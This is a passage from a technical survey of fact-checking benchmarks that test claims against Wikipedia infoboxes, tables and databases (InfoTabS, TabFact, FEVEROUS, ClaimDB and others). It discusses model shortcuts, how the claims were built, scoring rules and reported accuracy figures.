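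The model therefore reached more than half of its correct verdicts without detectably using the relevant evidence. This method probably underestimates how much of the evidence the model used, since a field can contribute to a verdict without being decisive. Removing all the relevant fields together avoids much of that problem, but the results were still poor.

### Changing the facts

The wording of the claims explains much of this. For 942 examples based on the standard set, annotators left the claim unchanged but edited the infobox so that a supported claim became refuted or the reverse. The model's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the original supported and refuted claims to 44.0% on the edited versions. The accuracy of a model given only the claim fell from 60.9% to 27.7%, because its predictions stayed the same when the correct labels changed. The full model's higher accuracy on the edited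 versions shows that it used the infobox to some extent, but it often followed the claim's wording when the infobox contradicted it.

Editing the claims instead gave a similar result. The full model stayed at about 69% when the edit preserved the verdict but fell to 51.5% when the edit reversed it.

RoBERTa may also have relied on original facts memorized in pretraining. In 11.8% of the edited examples, the full model was right about the original infobox and wrong about the edited one, although the claim-only model was wrong on the original. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues attribute these errors to memorization, since the claim's wording would not have led to the original answer. However, in another 11.4%, the full model was wrong on the original and right on the edited version. The claim's wording may explain many of these cases, but some could come from ordinary instability in the model's predictions,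 as could some of the errors attributed to memorization.

Retraining on altered examples did not solve the problem. Training on 100 reworded claims raised accuracy on claims with reversed verdicts from 51.5% to 57.9%, but lowered accuracy on the standard test set from 74.9% to 67.4%. Training on edited infoboxes led to the same trade-off. A model that had learned to read the infobox should have done well on both kinds of claims, so this model seems to have replaced some of its old shortcuts with new ones.

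A correct label on InfoTabS is therefore weak evidence that a model has checked the claim. The risk is greatest when an infobox changes, for example after a politician remarries, because the model may give the same label it would have given before the change.

### Making the model choose its evidence

One response is to require the model to pick out the relevant fields before it judges the claim. *Right for the Right Reason* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the marking of relevant fields to the training set, again with five annotators per claim. The researchers hid the verdict labels so that these wouldn't influence the annotators. Individual annotators agreed with the majority at an average F1 of 89%, and the researchers kept 16,248 of the 16,538 training claims. Across InfoTabS, 54% of claims have one relevant field and 38% have two.

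NEI claims have relevant fields too. The infobox for the album *Breakfast in America* gives its recording dates as May to December 1978. These dates don't show whether most of the recording took place in December, but a reader would have to check them before deciding that the answer is missing. With these fields marked, InfoTabS can distinguish a system that found the relevant field from one that answered NEI without finding it, which FEVER can't do for NEI claims.

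In their system, one model selects fields and a second receives only those fields and the claim. Neeraja and colleagues' method, which keeps four fields, had an F1 of 33% on the standard set, partly because most claims need only one or two, so at least half of the fields it returns are usually irrelevant. Returning at most two fields and giving extra weight to exact word matches raised this to 71%. A selector trained on the new annotations reached about 84% on the standard set and 87% on the reworded set, close to the human figure of 89% on both. On new topics, which have unfamiliar keys, it reached only about 73%, compared with 89% for people.

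The full system's verdicts improved on the earlier baseline by 1.6, 3.8 and 4.2 points on the standard, reworded and new-topic sets. The second model receives only the selected fields, so it can't use anything else in the infobox. It can still ignore those fields and base its verdict on the claim's wording. The design therefore makes errors easier to trace but doesn't guarantee that the model used the evidence.

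### Names, numbers and counting

Shankarampeta, Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training*, instead turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Their model receives the infobox and the claim with a blank between them and fills the blank with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". RoBERTa was pretrained on a similar exercise, so this format should make better use of what the model learned in pretraining. With four fields per infobox, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points across the three test sets.

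They then tested both versions on altered claims. With eight fields per infobox, ordinary RoBERTa fell from 76.6% on the standard set to 56.1% when they changed numbers, 53.7% when they negated claims and 32.7% when they replaced people's names. The fill-in-the-blank version scored 57.8%, 58.1% and 24.7% on the same three changes, so it did better on negation but worse on names.

The result for names partly depends on a disputed labelling rule. Suppose a claim correctly names Peter Henderson as a producer of *Breakfast in America*, and an edit replaces him with John Doe. Shankarampeta and colleagues label every such claim NEI, while Gupta, Bhat and colleagues treat replacing a name in a supported claim as refuting it. The second rule assumes that the infobox lists all the producers, but infoboxes aren't guaranteed to be complete. Under the first rule, a model that answers "refuted" is marked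 wrong even though it has detected the change.

Counting is also difficult for models. Kurosawa and Yanaka wrote up to 21 variants of each of 105 InfoTabS claims that involve a number. For Karachi, whose infobox lists six districts, the variants include "less than five", "exactly six" and "more than seven". A model solves a set of variants only if it gets every one right. Neeraja and colleagues' best system solved 3% of the sets, and in all of those every answer was NEI. A system that translates the infobox and claim into formal logic solved 31%.

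This test counts "Karachi has five districts" as supported because a city with six districts also has five, though many readers would call the claim false. This convention doesn't explain the whole failure, because Neeraja and colleagues' system scored just 19% on the variants with "exactly", which don't have this ambiguity.

### Reading infoboxes as images

Recent models can read an infobox as a picture, which removes the need to choose a text format. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *V-tableR1*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to name the row and column of each cell it uses, state the value, and only then reason to an answer. A second, larger model acts as a critic and scores those steps from 0 to 1. If f is the score for following the required format and p is the critic's score, a correct answer earns

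- f + 1 + b when p is high,
- f + 1 + b·p when p is in between,
- f + c when p is low,

where b is a bonus and c is a reduced credit for the answer. A lucky guess therefore earns less than a correct answer reached through the right cells.

V-tableR1 scored 88.9% on InfoTabS. The Qwen3-VL model it started from scored 77.3%, and a version fine-tuned on worked examples, without the critic, scored 87.3%, so most of the improvement came before the critic was involved. The training used TabFact and several sets of questions about tables, but not InfoTabS, so what the model learned carried over to infoboxes, although some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 92.4%.

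These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues report a single score on 1,200 examples without saying which set they come from, and each original test set has 1,800. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) also used 1,200 InfoTabS examples, which it got by removing the NEI claims from the development set. If Jiang and colleagues did the same, guessing would score 50% instead of 33%. This might also help explain how models scored higher than human majority votes, which matched the labels 79% to 84% of the time. Even so, GPT-4.1 scored 92.4%, so current models are almost certainly much better at this task than RoBERTa was.

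Plain accuracy has little room left to improve. *InterTab* (2026), another system that reads tables as images, scored 1.4 points higher on InfoTabS than Qwen3-VL-8B, which it describes as already strong there. But Jiang and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B at only 71.3%, below the smaller 4B version, so scores for the same model probably depend a good deal on the setup.

It is less clear whether the newer models use the right fields. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the reasoning of the 2-billion-parameter version of their model on 1,000 examples from all their datasets. On a scale of 1 to 5, its score for locating the right cells rose from 2.3 before training to 3.8 after, so many of its cell references were still imperfect. These grades are another model's judgement and don't separate infoboxes from other tables. Removing the relevant fields, as Gupta, Bhat and colleagues did, would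 test this more directly.

*RSAT* (2026) trained six small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models cited cells that existed, but those cells often didn't support the reasoning, and the average faithfulness score was 0.22 out of 1. Adding a reward for supported reasoning raised the score to 0.83. *RSAT* did not use InfoTabS, but the fields marked in InfoTabS would allow a similar check without using another model as the judge.

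## TabFact: checking claims against tables

In TabFact, a model receives a whole Wikipedia table with each claim and classifies the claim as supported or refuted by the table. Chen and colleagues collected 118,275 claims about 16,573 tables. Many claims depend on several rows, so counting and comparison are a much larger part of the task than in FEVER.

### How workers wrote the claims

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk began by writing true claims in batches of five. A batch of simple claims paid 45 cents, and each claim had to use only one row and stay close to its wording. A batch of complex claims paid 75 cents, and each claim had to combine several rows and reword the table's contents. The finished dataset has 50,244 simple claims and 68,031 complex ones.

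Workers then turned true claims into false ones. They had to keep the style and length of the original and could not just add "not" or "never", as many of FEVER's annotators had done. As a result, BERT trained on the claims alone scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, whereas it had done far better than chance on FEVER. A model of that generation that scores well above 50% on TabFact must therefore be using information from the table.

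In TabFact, the evidence for a claim is the entire table. Chen and colleagues did not mark which cells support or refute the claim, so a model can't lose points for using the wrong ones. They included only tables with fewer than 50 rows and fewer than 10 columns, and left out those with complicated layouts.

### One claim, two ways to check it

One of the tables covers congressional elections in five California districts. Three of its columns are enough for an example:

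| Incumbent | Party | Result |
|---|---|---|
| John E. Moss | democratic | re-elected |
| Phillip Burton | democratic | re-elected |
| George Paul Miller | democratic | lost renomination, democratic hold |
| Jerome R. Waldie | republican | re-elected |
| John J. Mcfall | republican | re-elected |

A false claim about this table, slightly shortened, is that there are two Democrats and three Republicans. The party column lists three Democrats and two Republicans, so the table refutes the claim. The full table also has a candidates column, which contradicts the party column by marking Waldie and McFall as Democrats. The claim is false by either column, but TabFact doesn't record which one the annotator used.

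Table-BERT, one of two methods Chen and colleagues tried, treats the task as NLI. For this claim it keeps only the party column and turns it into text such as "row one's party is democratic; row two's party is democratic". BERT takes this text and the claim as input and outputs the probability that the table supports the claim. Table-BERT has no separate step for counting, so BERT has to learn from examples that three mentions of "democratic" don't fit a claim of two Democrats.

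The Latent Program Algorithm (LPA) instead writes a short program and runs it on the table:

1. It matches words in the claim to cells and picks out the numbers. Here that gives "democratic", "republican", 2 and 3.
2. It searches for programs that use all of these values. It can combine about 50 functions, such as filtering rows, counting them and testing whether two numbers are equal. Words in the claim narrow the choice. For instance, "more" suggests a greater-than test.
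3. A small neural network scores how well each program fits the claim, and the output of the best one becomes the verdict.

A correct program for this claim is

count(party = democratic) = 2 AND count(party = republican) = 3.

The counts are 3 and 2, so the program returns false and the claim is refuted. The counting is exact, and anyone can read the program to see where the answer came from.

| Model | All test claims | Simple | Complex | Sample also given to people |
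|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, claim only | 50.5% | 51.0% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| Table-BERT, bare cells | 50.4% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Table-BERT, sentences read down the columns | 57.0% | 60.6% | 54.3% | 55.5% |
| Table-BERT, sentences read along the rows | 65.1% | 79.1% | 58.2% | 68.1% |
| LPA | 65.0% | 78.4% | 58.5% | 68.6% |
| Majority vote of five people | – | – | – | 92.1% |

LPA and the best version of Table-BERT perform almost the same. Both do fairly well on simple claims but score only about 8 points above guessing on complex ones.

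Table-BERT's score depends heavily on how the table is converted to text. It learned nothing from bare cells, although on InfoTabS a bare list of fields had worked as well as sentences. The missing connecting words may not fully explain this difference, because the two experiments also supplied field names differently. The InfoTabS list kept each key in the text next to its value, while the bare-cell version of Table-BERT supplied column names through a separate input that was not part of BERT's pretraining.

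### Where the two methods go wrong

To see which claims each method gets wrong, Chen and colleagues sorted 200 validation claims by the kind of reasoning they need. LPA did better on counting and on claims about the largest or smallest value. Table-BERT did much better on claims that depend on the meaning of words, where LPA barely beat guessing. For example, one claim is about winning two games, but the tennis table has a cell with the score "7-5, 6-4", and LPA has no function for interpreting a tennis score.

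Table-BERT has trouble when the relevant cells end up far apart in the text. In another tennis example, a long run of unrelated words separates "clay" from the other information needed to check the claim. The model is also inconsistent, sometimes misjudging an easy claim and getting a hard one right.

A more serious problem is that LPA often reaches the right verdict with the wrong program. Chen and colleagues checked 100 claims by hand and found that LPA had matched the words correctly in 58% of them. Its search had found a correct program for 51% of those, so it had one available for only about 30% of all claims. If LPA always chose a correct program when it had one and guessed on the rest, it would score about 65%, which matches its actual score.

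The training method encourages such errors. Nobody had written correct programs for LPA to learn from, so any program that returned the right label counted as a good example. For the election claim, a program could add 2 and 3 and then check whether five incumbents belong to both parties at once. It would return false, which is the right label, so it would count as a good example. Someone who reads LPA's programs can see this kind of mistake, but the accuracy score doesn't reflect it.

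### Naming the cells as well

Researchers can use SEM-TAB-FACTS, a set of claims about tables from scientific articles, to check whether a model used the right cells, which they can't do with TabFact. *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition built on this dataset. Many of its tables have multi-level headers, unlike TabFact's.

The competition had two parts. In task A, a system labels each claim as supported, refuted or unknown. In task B, it marks every cell in the table as relevant or irrelevant to the claim. A cell is relevant if it belongs to the smallest set of cells that settles the claim. Wang and colleagues explain this by asking whether a person could still reach the verdict if all the other cells were blurred out. If a claim has several smallest sets, the dataset contains all of them, and a system receives the highest score it earns against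 any of them.

Under this rule, not counting headers, three cells that contain "democratic" are enough to refute the claim that the election table has two Democrats, but all five party cells are needed to confirm that it has exactly three.

The test set has 653 claims about 52 tables. Task A is to reach a verdict on each claim, task B is to find the cells that provide the evidence, and both are scored with F1. The best official score on task A was 84.5, or 88.7 without the claims whose correct label is unknown, by a team called King001 that combined 60 models. The best official score on task B was 65.2, compared with 47.4 for marking the cells that share words with the claim. The team that won task B scored only 69.3 on task A. An unofficial entry scored 88.7 on task B, but the organisers could not confirm that its team had not used the test data.

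Systems had the most trouble finding the evidence for refuted claims. Refuted claims made up 86% of the claims on which systems' cell scores were below 30, while supported claims made up 74% of those with scores above 70. True claims often repeat values from their evidence, which makes the right cells easy to spot, but a false claim may contain a value that appears in the wrong row or nowhere in the table.

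Systems were also poor at recognising unknown claims. On average, the official entries identified 43 of the 131 in the test set and labelled another 72 as supported. The training data contained no unknown claims, so teams that wanted examples had to create their own. A model trained only on TabFact would also have seen no unknown claims.

### Programs and agents in 2025 and 2026

LPA searched through combinations of functions that people had written, but newer language models can write the whole program themselves. In *RePanda*, Chegini, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to turn each claim into a line of code for pandas, a Python library for working with tables. One claim about a 1952 season of Australian football is that North Melbourne was the home team at Lake Oval. RePanda's program selects the row with that venue and tests whether the home team is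 North Melbourne. It returns false because the home team was South Melbourne.

RePanda, which checks claims by writing programs, scored 84.1% on TabFact. The same model trained to give a verdict directly scored 67.9%, not much better than Table-BERT six years earlier. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of programs, because RePanda learned from programs written by DeepSeek-Chat, a model with 671 billion parameters, while the direct version learned only from labels. Without that training, the small model scored 51.8% when it wrote programs. DeepSeek-Chat itself scored 82.6%.

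RePanda's training data may also contain programs that return the right label without properly checking the claim. When one of DeepSeek-Chat's programs gave the wrong answer, Chegini and colleagues showed the model the correct label and had it revise the code. These revisions, together with repairs to code that crashed, raised the share of programs with the right output from 79% to 96%.

Even so, what RePanda learned from TabFact seems to carry over to other data. Chegini and colleagues made 600 new claims, half of them false, from a different collection of questions about Wikipedia tables. RePanda got 87.0% of these right without further training. TAPAS, an older model pretrained on tables, got 60.2%.

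Other systems work through a table in several steps, filtering rows or adding columns until the answer is easy to see. A system like this can drop a column that it still needs, or keep going after it should have stopped. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, try to prevent this by scoring the table after every step. For a query Q and a table written out as text T, the score in their system, RE-TAB, is

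score = LCS(Q, T) / length of T,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Removing an irrelevant column shortens T and raises the score. Removing a column that the query mentions reduces the overlap. The model sees the score as it works, and RE-TAB makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest total.

Kwok and colleagues added RE-TAB to two existing methods, both using OpenAI's old GPT-3.5. With Chain-of-Table, which applies one operation after another, accuracy on TabFact rose from 82.6% to 92.4%. With Tree-of-Table, which first splits the query into smaller ones, it rose from 81.5% to 91.3%. They tested only 200 claims, so each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The improvement is probably real, but the sample is too small to distinguish RE-TAB's accuracy from that of rival systems they list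 at 90.6% and 91.3%.

A score based on matching words could also mislead when the query and the table use different terms for the same thing. To test this, Kwok and colleagues reworded the text, converted units and made similar changes in 1,063 pairs of good and bad intermediate tables, and the good table kept the higher score in every pair.

*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reports an even higher TabFact score of 94.3%. Thucy is a group of language-model agents that check claims against databases. One agent surveys the available data, another works out how the tables are related, and a third writes queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A fourth directs the others, gives the verdict, and returns the SQL queries behind it so that a user can rerun or change them.

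These scores are about as high as the 92.1% that people achieved by majority vote, although the samples differ. TabFact therefore has little room left to separate good systems from better ones, and some of the remaining errors may be in its labels. A score above 90% shows that a system can judge a claim when it is given the right table, and that table is small, tidy and contains the answer. The score doesn't measure whether the system can find the table, combine it with others, identify the relevant cells or notice when the answer is missing.

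### When the data is too large to read

TabFact's tables also fit easily into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, but many official datasets don't. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) contains 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. Each claim comes with one database, which on average has 11 tables, 4.6 million rows and about 110 million tokens of text. Even models built for long inputs can read only 1 or 2 million tokens, so a model has to query the database instead of reading it.

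The claims come from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases with SQL queries that answer them. Theologitis and colleagues kept the questions whose queries combine a lot of data, for example by averaging it, sorting it or joining at least three tables. They ran the queries and had GPT-5 write claims from the results. One question is which five California cities have the lowest school enrolment, and a false claim made from it names three other cities.

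GPT-5 also wrote three kinds of NEI claims: claims about things the database doesn't cover, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, and opinions. Three models from other companies then checked every claim, and a claim was removed if any of them objected to it.

Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three labels. Each model could run up to 20 SQL queries per claim. Seventeen of the models scored below 55%. The table shows the three best models and two open ones.

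| Model | Accuracy | Share of NEI claims it recognised | Share of its NEI verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 68.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 67.3% | 96.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 86.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 94.0% | 45.0% |

The three leading models often gave a definite verdict when the database contained no answer. Qwen3-8B instead answered "not enough information" (NEI) to many claims it could have settled. All 30 models were small or mid-sized, so the results don't show how well the largest models of 2026 would do.

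Faulty SQL explains few of the errors. About 93% of GPT-5-mini's queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's ran successfully, which suggests that the models more often wrote valid queries for the wrong information. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the refuted claims but only 75% of the supported ones, and it labelled nearly all the other supported claims as refuted. One likely reason is that a slightly wrong query returns a different answer from the one in the claim, which makes a true claim look false but usually doesn't make a false claim look true.

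Without the database, GPT-5-mini scored 36.7% on ClaimDB, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it wasn't relying on remembered facts. This is a weaker test than the claim-only baselines for FEVER and TabFact, because those models were trained on their datasets' labels. A model trained on ClaimDB might learn that a claim beginning with "if", or one about which town has the "most nurturing" schools, is usually NEI.

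*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by requiring the system to find the right table. Its 78,503 claims draw on 434 tables from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes economic and social statistics. The tables average nearly 600,000 rows.

The "frames" in the title are common patterns of meaning, such as holding a rank or comparing two points in time. Devasier and colleagues used them to define six types of claim. One type covers claims that a country is among the top or bottom few on some measure, and another covers claims that a figure has risen or fallen for at least eight years in a row. An algorithm searches the tables for data that fits a type, and a language model turns the data into a claim in English, Chinese, Spanish or Hindi. The researchers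 made false claims by changing a number, a rank, a length of time or the direction of a trend. Native speakers approved about 90% of a sample of the English, Chinese and Spanish claims but only 66% of the Hindi ones.

The baseline system splits a claim into parts, searches for the table closest to each part, writes an SQL query and judges the result. It scored 15.5% on the claims that people had checked, and 36.0% when given the correct table. On the full test set it scored 9.3%.

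These scores are lower than the 50% that random guessing between true and false would get because the system could also answer NEI. No claim in the dataset has that label, so the 53% of predictions that were NEI were all wrong. Most of the difficulty was in the search. The system found the right table for 32% of the parts it checked and the right data for 18%. Asking a language model to fill in a missing figure from memory helped little, as it got the figure exactly right only 2% of the time.

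Devasier and colleagues also tested TabSQLify, an earlier system that uses SQL to cut a table down before reasoning about it. Kwok and colleagues list its TabFact score as 78.3%, but it scored only 6.4% on the OECD claims, even with the correct table supplied. The two tests used different language models, so table size may not account for the whole drop. Removing the claims that people had judged to be bad didn't improve the score, so poorly written claims don't explain the drop.

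## FEVEROUS: sentences and table cells in one benchmark

Many claims in FEVEROUS need a sentence and a table cell together as evidence, whereas FEVER uses only sentences and TabFact only tables. The dataset has 87,026 claims, with an average of 1.4 gold sentences and 3.3 gold cells each. A system has to find this evidence in a copy of Wikipedia with 95.6 million sentences and 11.8 million tables. About 40% of the gold evidence sets contain only sentences, about a third contain only cells, and the rest contain both.

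### From a highlighted passage to a verdict

Aly and colleagues gave each claim writer a highlighted part of a Wikipedia page, either four consecutive sentences or a table of 5 to 50 rows. Tables were highlighted twice as often as sentences. The writer produced three claims for each highlight. The first used only the highlighted material, for example by comparing several cells. The second added information from elsewhere on the page or from a different page. The third altered one of the first two, for instance by negating it or swapping a name.

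A different annotator then checked each claim without seeing the writer's evidence or intended verdict. The annotator searched Wikipedia freely, marked the sentences and cells that supported or refuted the claim, and chose a verdict. The interface showed the context of each sentence or cell, such as its page title and headers, so the annotator could judge whether it was clear enough or needed more evidence.

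Because the checker started from scratch, the evidence often has a different form from the material behind the claim. About two-thirds of the claims began with a table, yet the largest group of evidence sets contains only sentences. This is partly because many claims include information from outside the highlight. Aly and colleagues also suspect that some writers combined a table with text without knowing that a single sentence contained the same information.

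The recorded evidence type depends partly on where the annotator looked. Annotators could record up to three alternative evidence sets, but only 7,468 annotations have more than one. If a fact appears in both a sentence and an infobox, and the annotator marked only the sentence, a system that finds the infobox gets no credit for it.

Aly and colleagues also changed two of FEVER's labelling rules. They found it unnatural to label "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI when the evidence describes her as Colombian, so they told annotators to choose "refuted" if the evidence would make them feel misled by the claim. They also required annotators to provide the most relevant evidence they could find for NEI claims. A model trained on FEVER may therefore lose points on FEVEROUS for following the old rules, whatever form the evidence takes.

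### Infoboxes among the tables

Aly and colleagues treat infoboxes and lists as kinds of table. A gold unit's identifier shows whether it is a sentence or a cell, but not whether a cell comes from an infobox. They also don't report separate results for infobox cells, so their results can't show whether infobox fields are easier to find or read than ordinary cells.

Researchers could still separate infoboxes from other tables, because the dataset's copy of Wikipedia marks which tables are infoboxes. Kotonya, Spooner and colleagues (2021) found infoboxes in 26.5% of the training evidence sets and other tables in 33.9% (*Graph Reasoning with Context-Aware Linearization for Interpretable Fact Extraction and Verification*). Nearly half of the sets with table evidence therefore include an infobox. A FEVEROUS result for "tables" combines the two evidence types that InfoTabS and TabFact test separately.

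Most of the table claims in FEVEROUS need less calculation than those in TabFact. *TabVer* (2024) reports the operations needed for 160 sampled claims that have only table evidence. Of these, 143 require copying a value from a cell, 28 counting, 12 a comparison and 3 finding the largest or smallest value (a claim can need more than one operation). In TabFact, more than half of the claims come from batches in which workers had to combine several rows.

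### Scoring the *Red Sundown* claim

According to one claim in FEVEROUS, Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay of the film *Red Sundown* from a story by Lewis B. Patten, whose frequent pen names included Joseph Wayne, Lee Leighton and Lewis Ford. The evidence supporting the claim consists of two cells in the film's infobox, which name Berkeley and Patten, and a sentence on Patten's page that gives the pen names.

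Let y be the recorded verdict, ŷ the system's verdict and Ê the evidence it returns. The FEVEROUS score for one claim is

score = 1 if ŷ = y and E ⊆ Ê for at least one gold evidence set E,

score = 0 otherwise.

The condition E ⊆ Ê means that the system returned everything in E, possibly with other material. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over all claims. For *Red Sundown*, E contains the two cells and the sentence:

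| Evidence returned | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both cells and the sentence | Supported | 1 |
| Both cells, without the sentence | Supported | 0 |
| Both cells and the sentence | NEI | 0 |
| Both cells and the sentence, plus 23 irrelevant cells and 4 irrelevant sentences | Supported | 1 |

A system that reaches the right verdict and finds two of the three units but misses the sentence scores the same as a system that found nothing. This is strict but reasonable, because without the sentence the system has no evidence for the pen names and so has not checked the whole claim.

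The last row of the table shows a weakness in the score, which does not penalize unnecessary evidence. Aly and colleagues left out precision so that systems would not lose points for good evidence that annotators had not marked. Instead, they limited each answer to 5 sentences and 25 cells. The cell limit is higher because claims tend to need more cells than sentences, and both limits are high enough for every gold set in the development and test data. But a system can return 30 sentences and cells for a typical claim that needs only three.

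A later experiment shows that submitting as much evidence as the benchmark allows can raise a system's score. The UnifEE system normally discards evidence that it rates as unlikely to be relevant. When Wu, Hu and Feng (2023) turned this filter off in *Enhancing Structured Evidence Extraction for Fact Verification*, UnifEE's score on the development set rose from 44.9% to 46.1%. Its precision fell from 19.0% to 12.5%, so a person checking the evidence would have had more irrelevant material to read.

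### What the baselines found

Aly and colleagues' baseline retrieves five pages, then ranks their sentences and tables separately by the words they share with the claim. It keeps five sentences and three tables. One RoBERTa model picks cells out of the tables, and another reads all the evidence as text and gives a verdict. Aly and colleagues also ran the system with sentences alone and with tables alone. These are the results on the test set:

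| Baseline | Claims with a complete evidence set found | FEVEROUS score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 19% | 12% |
| Tables only | 7% | 5% |
| Both | 29% | 18% |

The table-only score is less than half the sentence-only score, and the table-only baseline lost most of its points in the search for evidence. Each baseline can succeed only where an evidence set of its own type exists. Sentence-only sets make up 42% of the test data, compared with 33% for cell-only sets. When the sentence-only baseline found complete evidence, it also gave the right verdict about 63% of the time (12 out of 19). The corresponding figure for tables is about 70%, although rounding makes it very approximate. The lower table-only score therefore doesn't mean that cells are harder to read.

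Searching for cells takes an extra step because a system has to find the table and then choose cells within it. Even when Aly and colleagues supplied the right table, their model found only 69% of the gold cells, or 74% when the table contained just one gold cell. A claim that needs several cells scores zero if the system misses any of them.

The full baseline, which uses both sentences and table cells, found complete evidence for 29% of the claims, only 3 points more than the other two baselines combined. About a quarter of the test evidence sets mix sentences and cells, so the full baseline evidently completed few of these mixed sets.

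With gold evidence, the verdict model's F1 was 0.89 for supported claims, 0.87 for refuted claims and 0.34 for NEI claims. Only 3% of the training claims are NEI, so Aly and colleagues created more NEI examples by removing a sentence or a table from complete evidence sets. Without these examples, the F1 for NEI was 0.09.

### Guessing the evidence type from the claim

Aly and colleagues trained another model to predict, from the claim alone, whether the gold evidence would be sentences, cells or both. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always choosing the most common type. A search system could use these predictions to decide where to look first. The claim's wording is much less useful for predicting the verdict. A claim-only model reached 58%, against 56% for always answering "supported". In FEVER, the verdict was far easier to predict from the claim alone.

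The 62% figure complicates any comparison between evidence types in FEVEROUS. If a claim's wording helps predict its evidence type, then claims with cell evidence must differ from claims with sentence evidence in other ways too, and may, for example, contain more numbers or rankings. If a model scores lower on the cell claims, the cause might be the content of the claims rather than the format of the evidence.

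The 2,011 table-only claims described in *TabVer* are also refuted more often than FEVEROUS claims as a whole (62% compared with 39%). A model could get 62% of those table-only claims right by answering "refuted" whenever it received only cells. The imbalance may arise because disproving any one part of a claim is enough to refute it, so a single table may suffice, while supporting a claim requires evidence for every part.

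### When annotators disagree

Aly and colleagues had two or three annotators check some of the claims independently. They measured agreement on the verdict with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.65 overall, 0.92 when the annotators had chosen exactly the same evidence, and 0.11 when their evidence did not overlap.

Aly and colleagues conclude that the choice of evidence causes most of the disagreement. They also found that in a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one had answered NEI, although only 5% of claims have that label. This supports their conclusion, since presumably one annotator often found evidence that the other had missed.

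The kappa figures alone don't show whether choosing the same evidence leads annotators to agree or the reverse. Annotators are more likely to choose identical evidence for easy claims, on which they would probably have agreed anyway. An annotator who suspects a claim is false may also look for different evidence than one who expects it to be true. Some disagreements came from errors in reading the evidence rather than finding it, such as miscounting the cells in a long column.

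Pairs of annotators chose identical evidence for only 42% of the claims. For another 27%, one annotator's evidence included all of the other's plus more, which suggests that some gold sets contain more than a claim needs. A system that returns just the smaller, sufficient set scores zero if the larger one is the only gold set. Returning extra evidence protects against this, which is another reason to return as much evidence as the limit allows.

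### Reading sentences and cells together

The baseline combines sentences and table cells by turning everything into text. It writes each cell as its header, the word "is" and the value, then joins the results to the retrieved sentences. This lets RoBERTa relate any word in a cell to any word in a sentence, but the input no longer preserves the table's layout.

Kotonya and colleagues instead built a graph of the evidence. They wrote each cell as a sentence, with different templates for infoboxes and other tables. One infobox cell became "Current ranking of Barbora Krejčíková in Singles is No. 65". Each node in the graph is a sentence or cell paired with the claim, and every node is connected to every other. A neural network passes information along these connections, learns how much weight to give each node, and combines them into a verdict. The system scored 22.5% on the test set, compared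 with 17.7% for the baseline. The graph may explain only part of this improvement, because the system also found complete evidence for more claims, 37% of the development set compared with 30%.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Channel Evidence Fusion for Fact Verification over Texts and Tables*, argue that any conversion loses some of the original context. Their system, DCUF, therefore converts all the evidence twice, once into text and once into a table:

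1. In the text channel, an infobox cell becomes a sentence such as "Production: Running time of The Simpsons is 21-24 minutes." A cell from another table becomes "Season premiere for 1 is December 17, 1989", placed next to other cells from the same column so that the model can compare them. RoBERTa reads the result together with the retrieved sentences.
2. In the table channel, each retrieved sentence becomes a cell under the title of its page. The system removes rows and columns with no selected cells from the real tables, then stacks everything into one large table. TAPAS, the model pretrained on tables, reads it.
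3. A final layer combines the outputs of the two models and predicts the verdict.

To see what each channel contributed, Hu and colleagues removed them in turn. They also tried the baseline's verdict model with the evidence that their own search had found. These are the results on the development set:

| Verdict model | FEVEROUS score | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF, both channels | 35.8% | 72.9% |
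| Text channel only | 35.2% | 72.1% |
| Table channel only | 32.4% | 66.8% |
| Baseline's verdict model | 27.9% | 58.4% |

The text channel alone does almost as well as the full system. Both channels contain all the evidence, so removing the table channel still leaves the cells in the text channel, and the result doesn't show that the cells were unimportant. The two models being compared also had different training. RoBERTa had already been trained on several NLI datasets, including a version of FEVER, while TAPAS had been trained on TabFact, where no cell contains a sentence retrieved from an article.

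The text channel works well even though some of its sentences are poor. For example, one table lists actors in *The Simpsons*, and its first column has the header "Episodes". DCUF's rule treats the first column as the subject of each row, so it produced "Actor for 179 is Marcia Wallace."

In *Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning for Fact Checking over Texts and Tables*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison by giving several verdict models the same retrieved evidence. Their own system, HeterFC, uses a graph in which each node is a word rather than a whole sentence or cell. It links nearby words within a sentence, nearby words within the text made from a cell and its headers, and occurrences of the same word in different pieces of evidence, with separate learned weights for each kind of link. HeterFC also reads all the evidence as ordinary text and combines the two results.

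| Verdict model | How it combines the evidence | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| GEAR | Graph of whole units, designed for FEVER | 24.8% |
| KGAT | Graph of whole units, designed for FEVER | 30.4% |
| RoBERTa | One continuous text | 33.4% |
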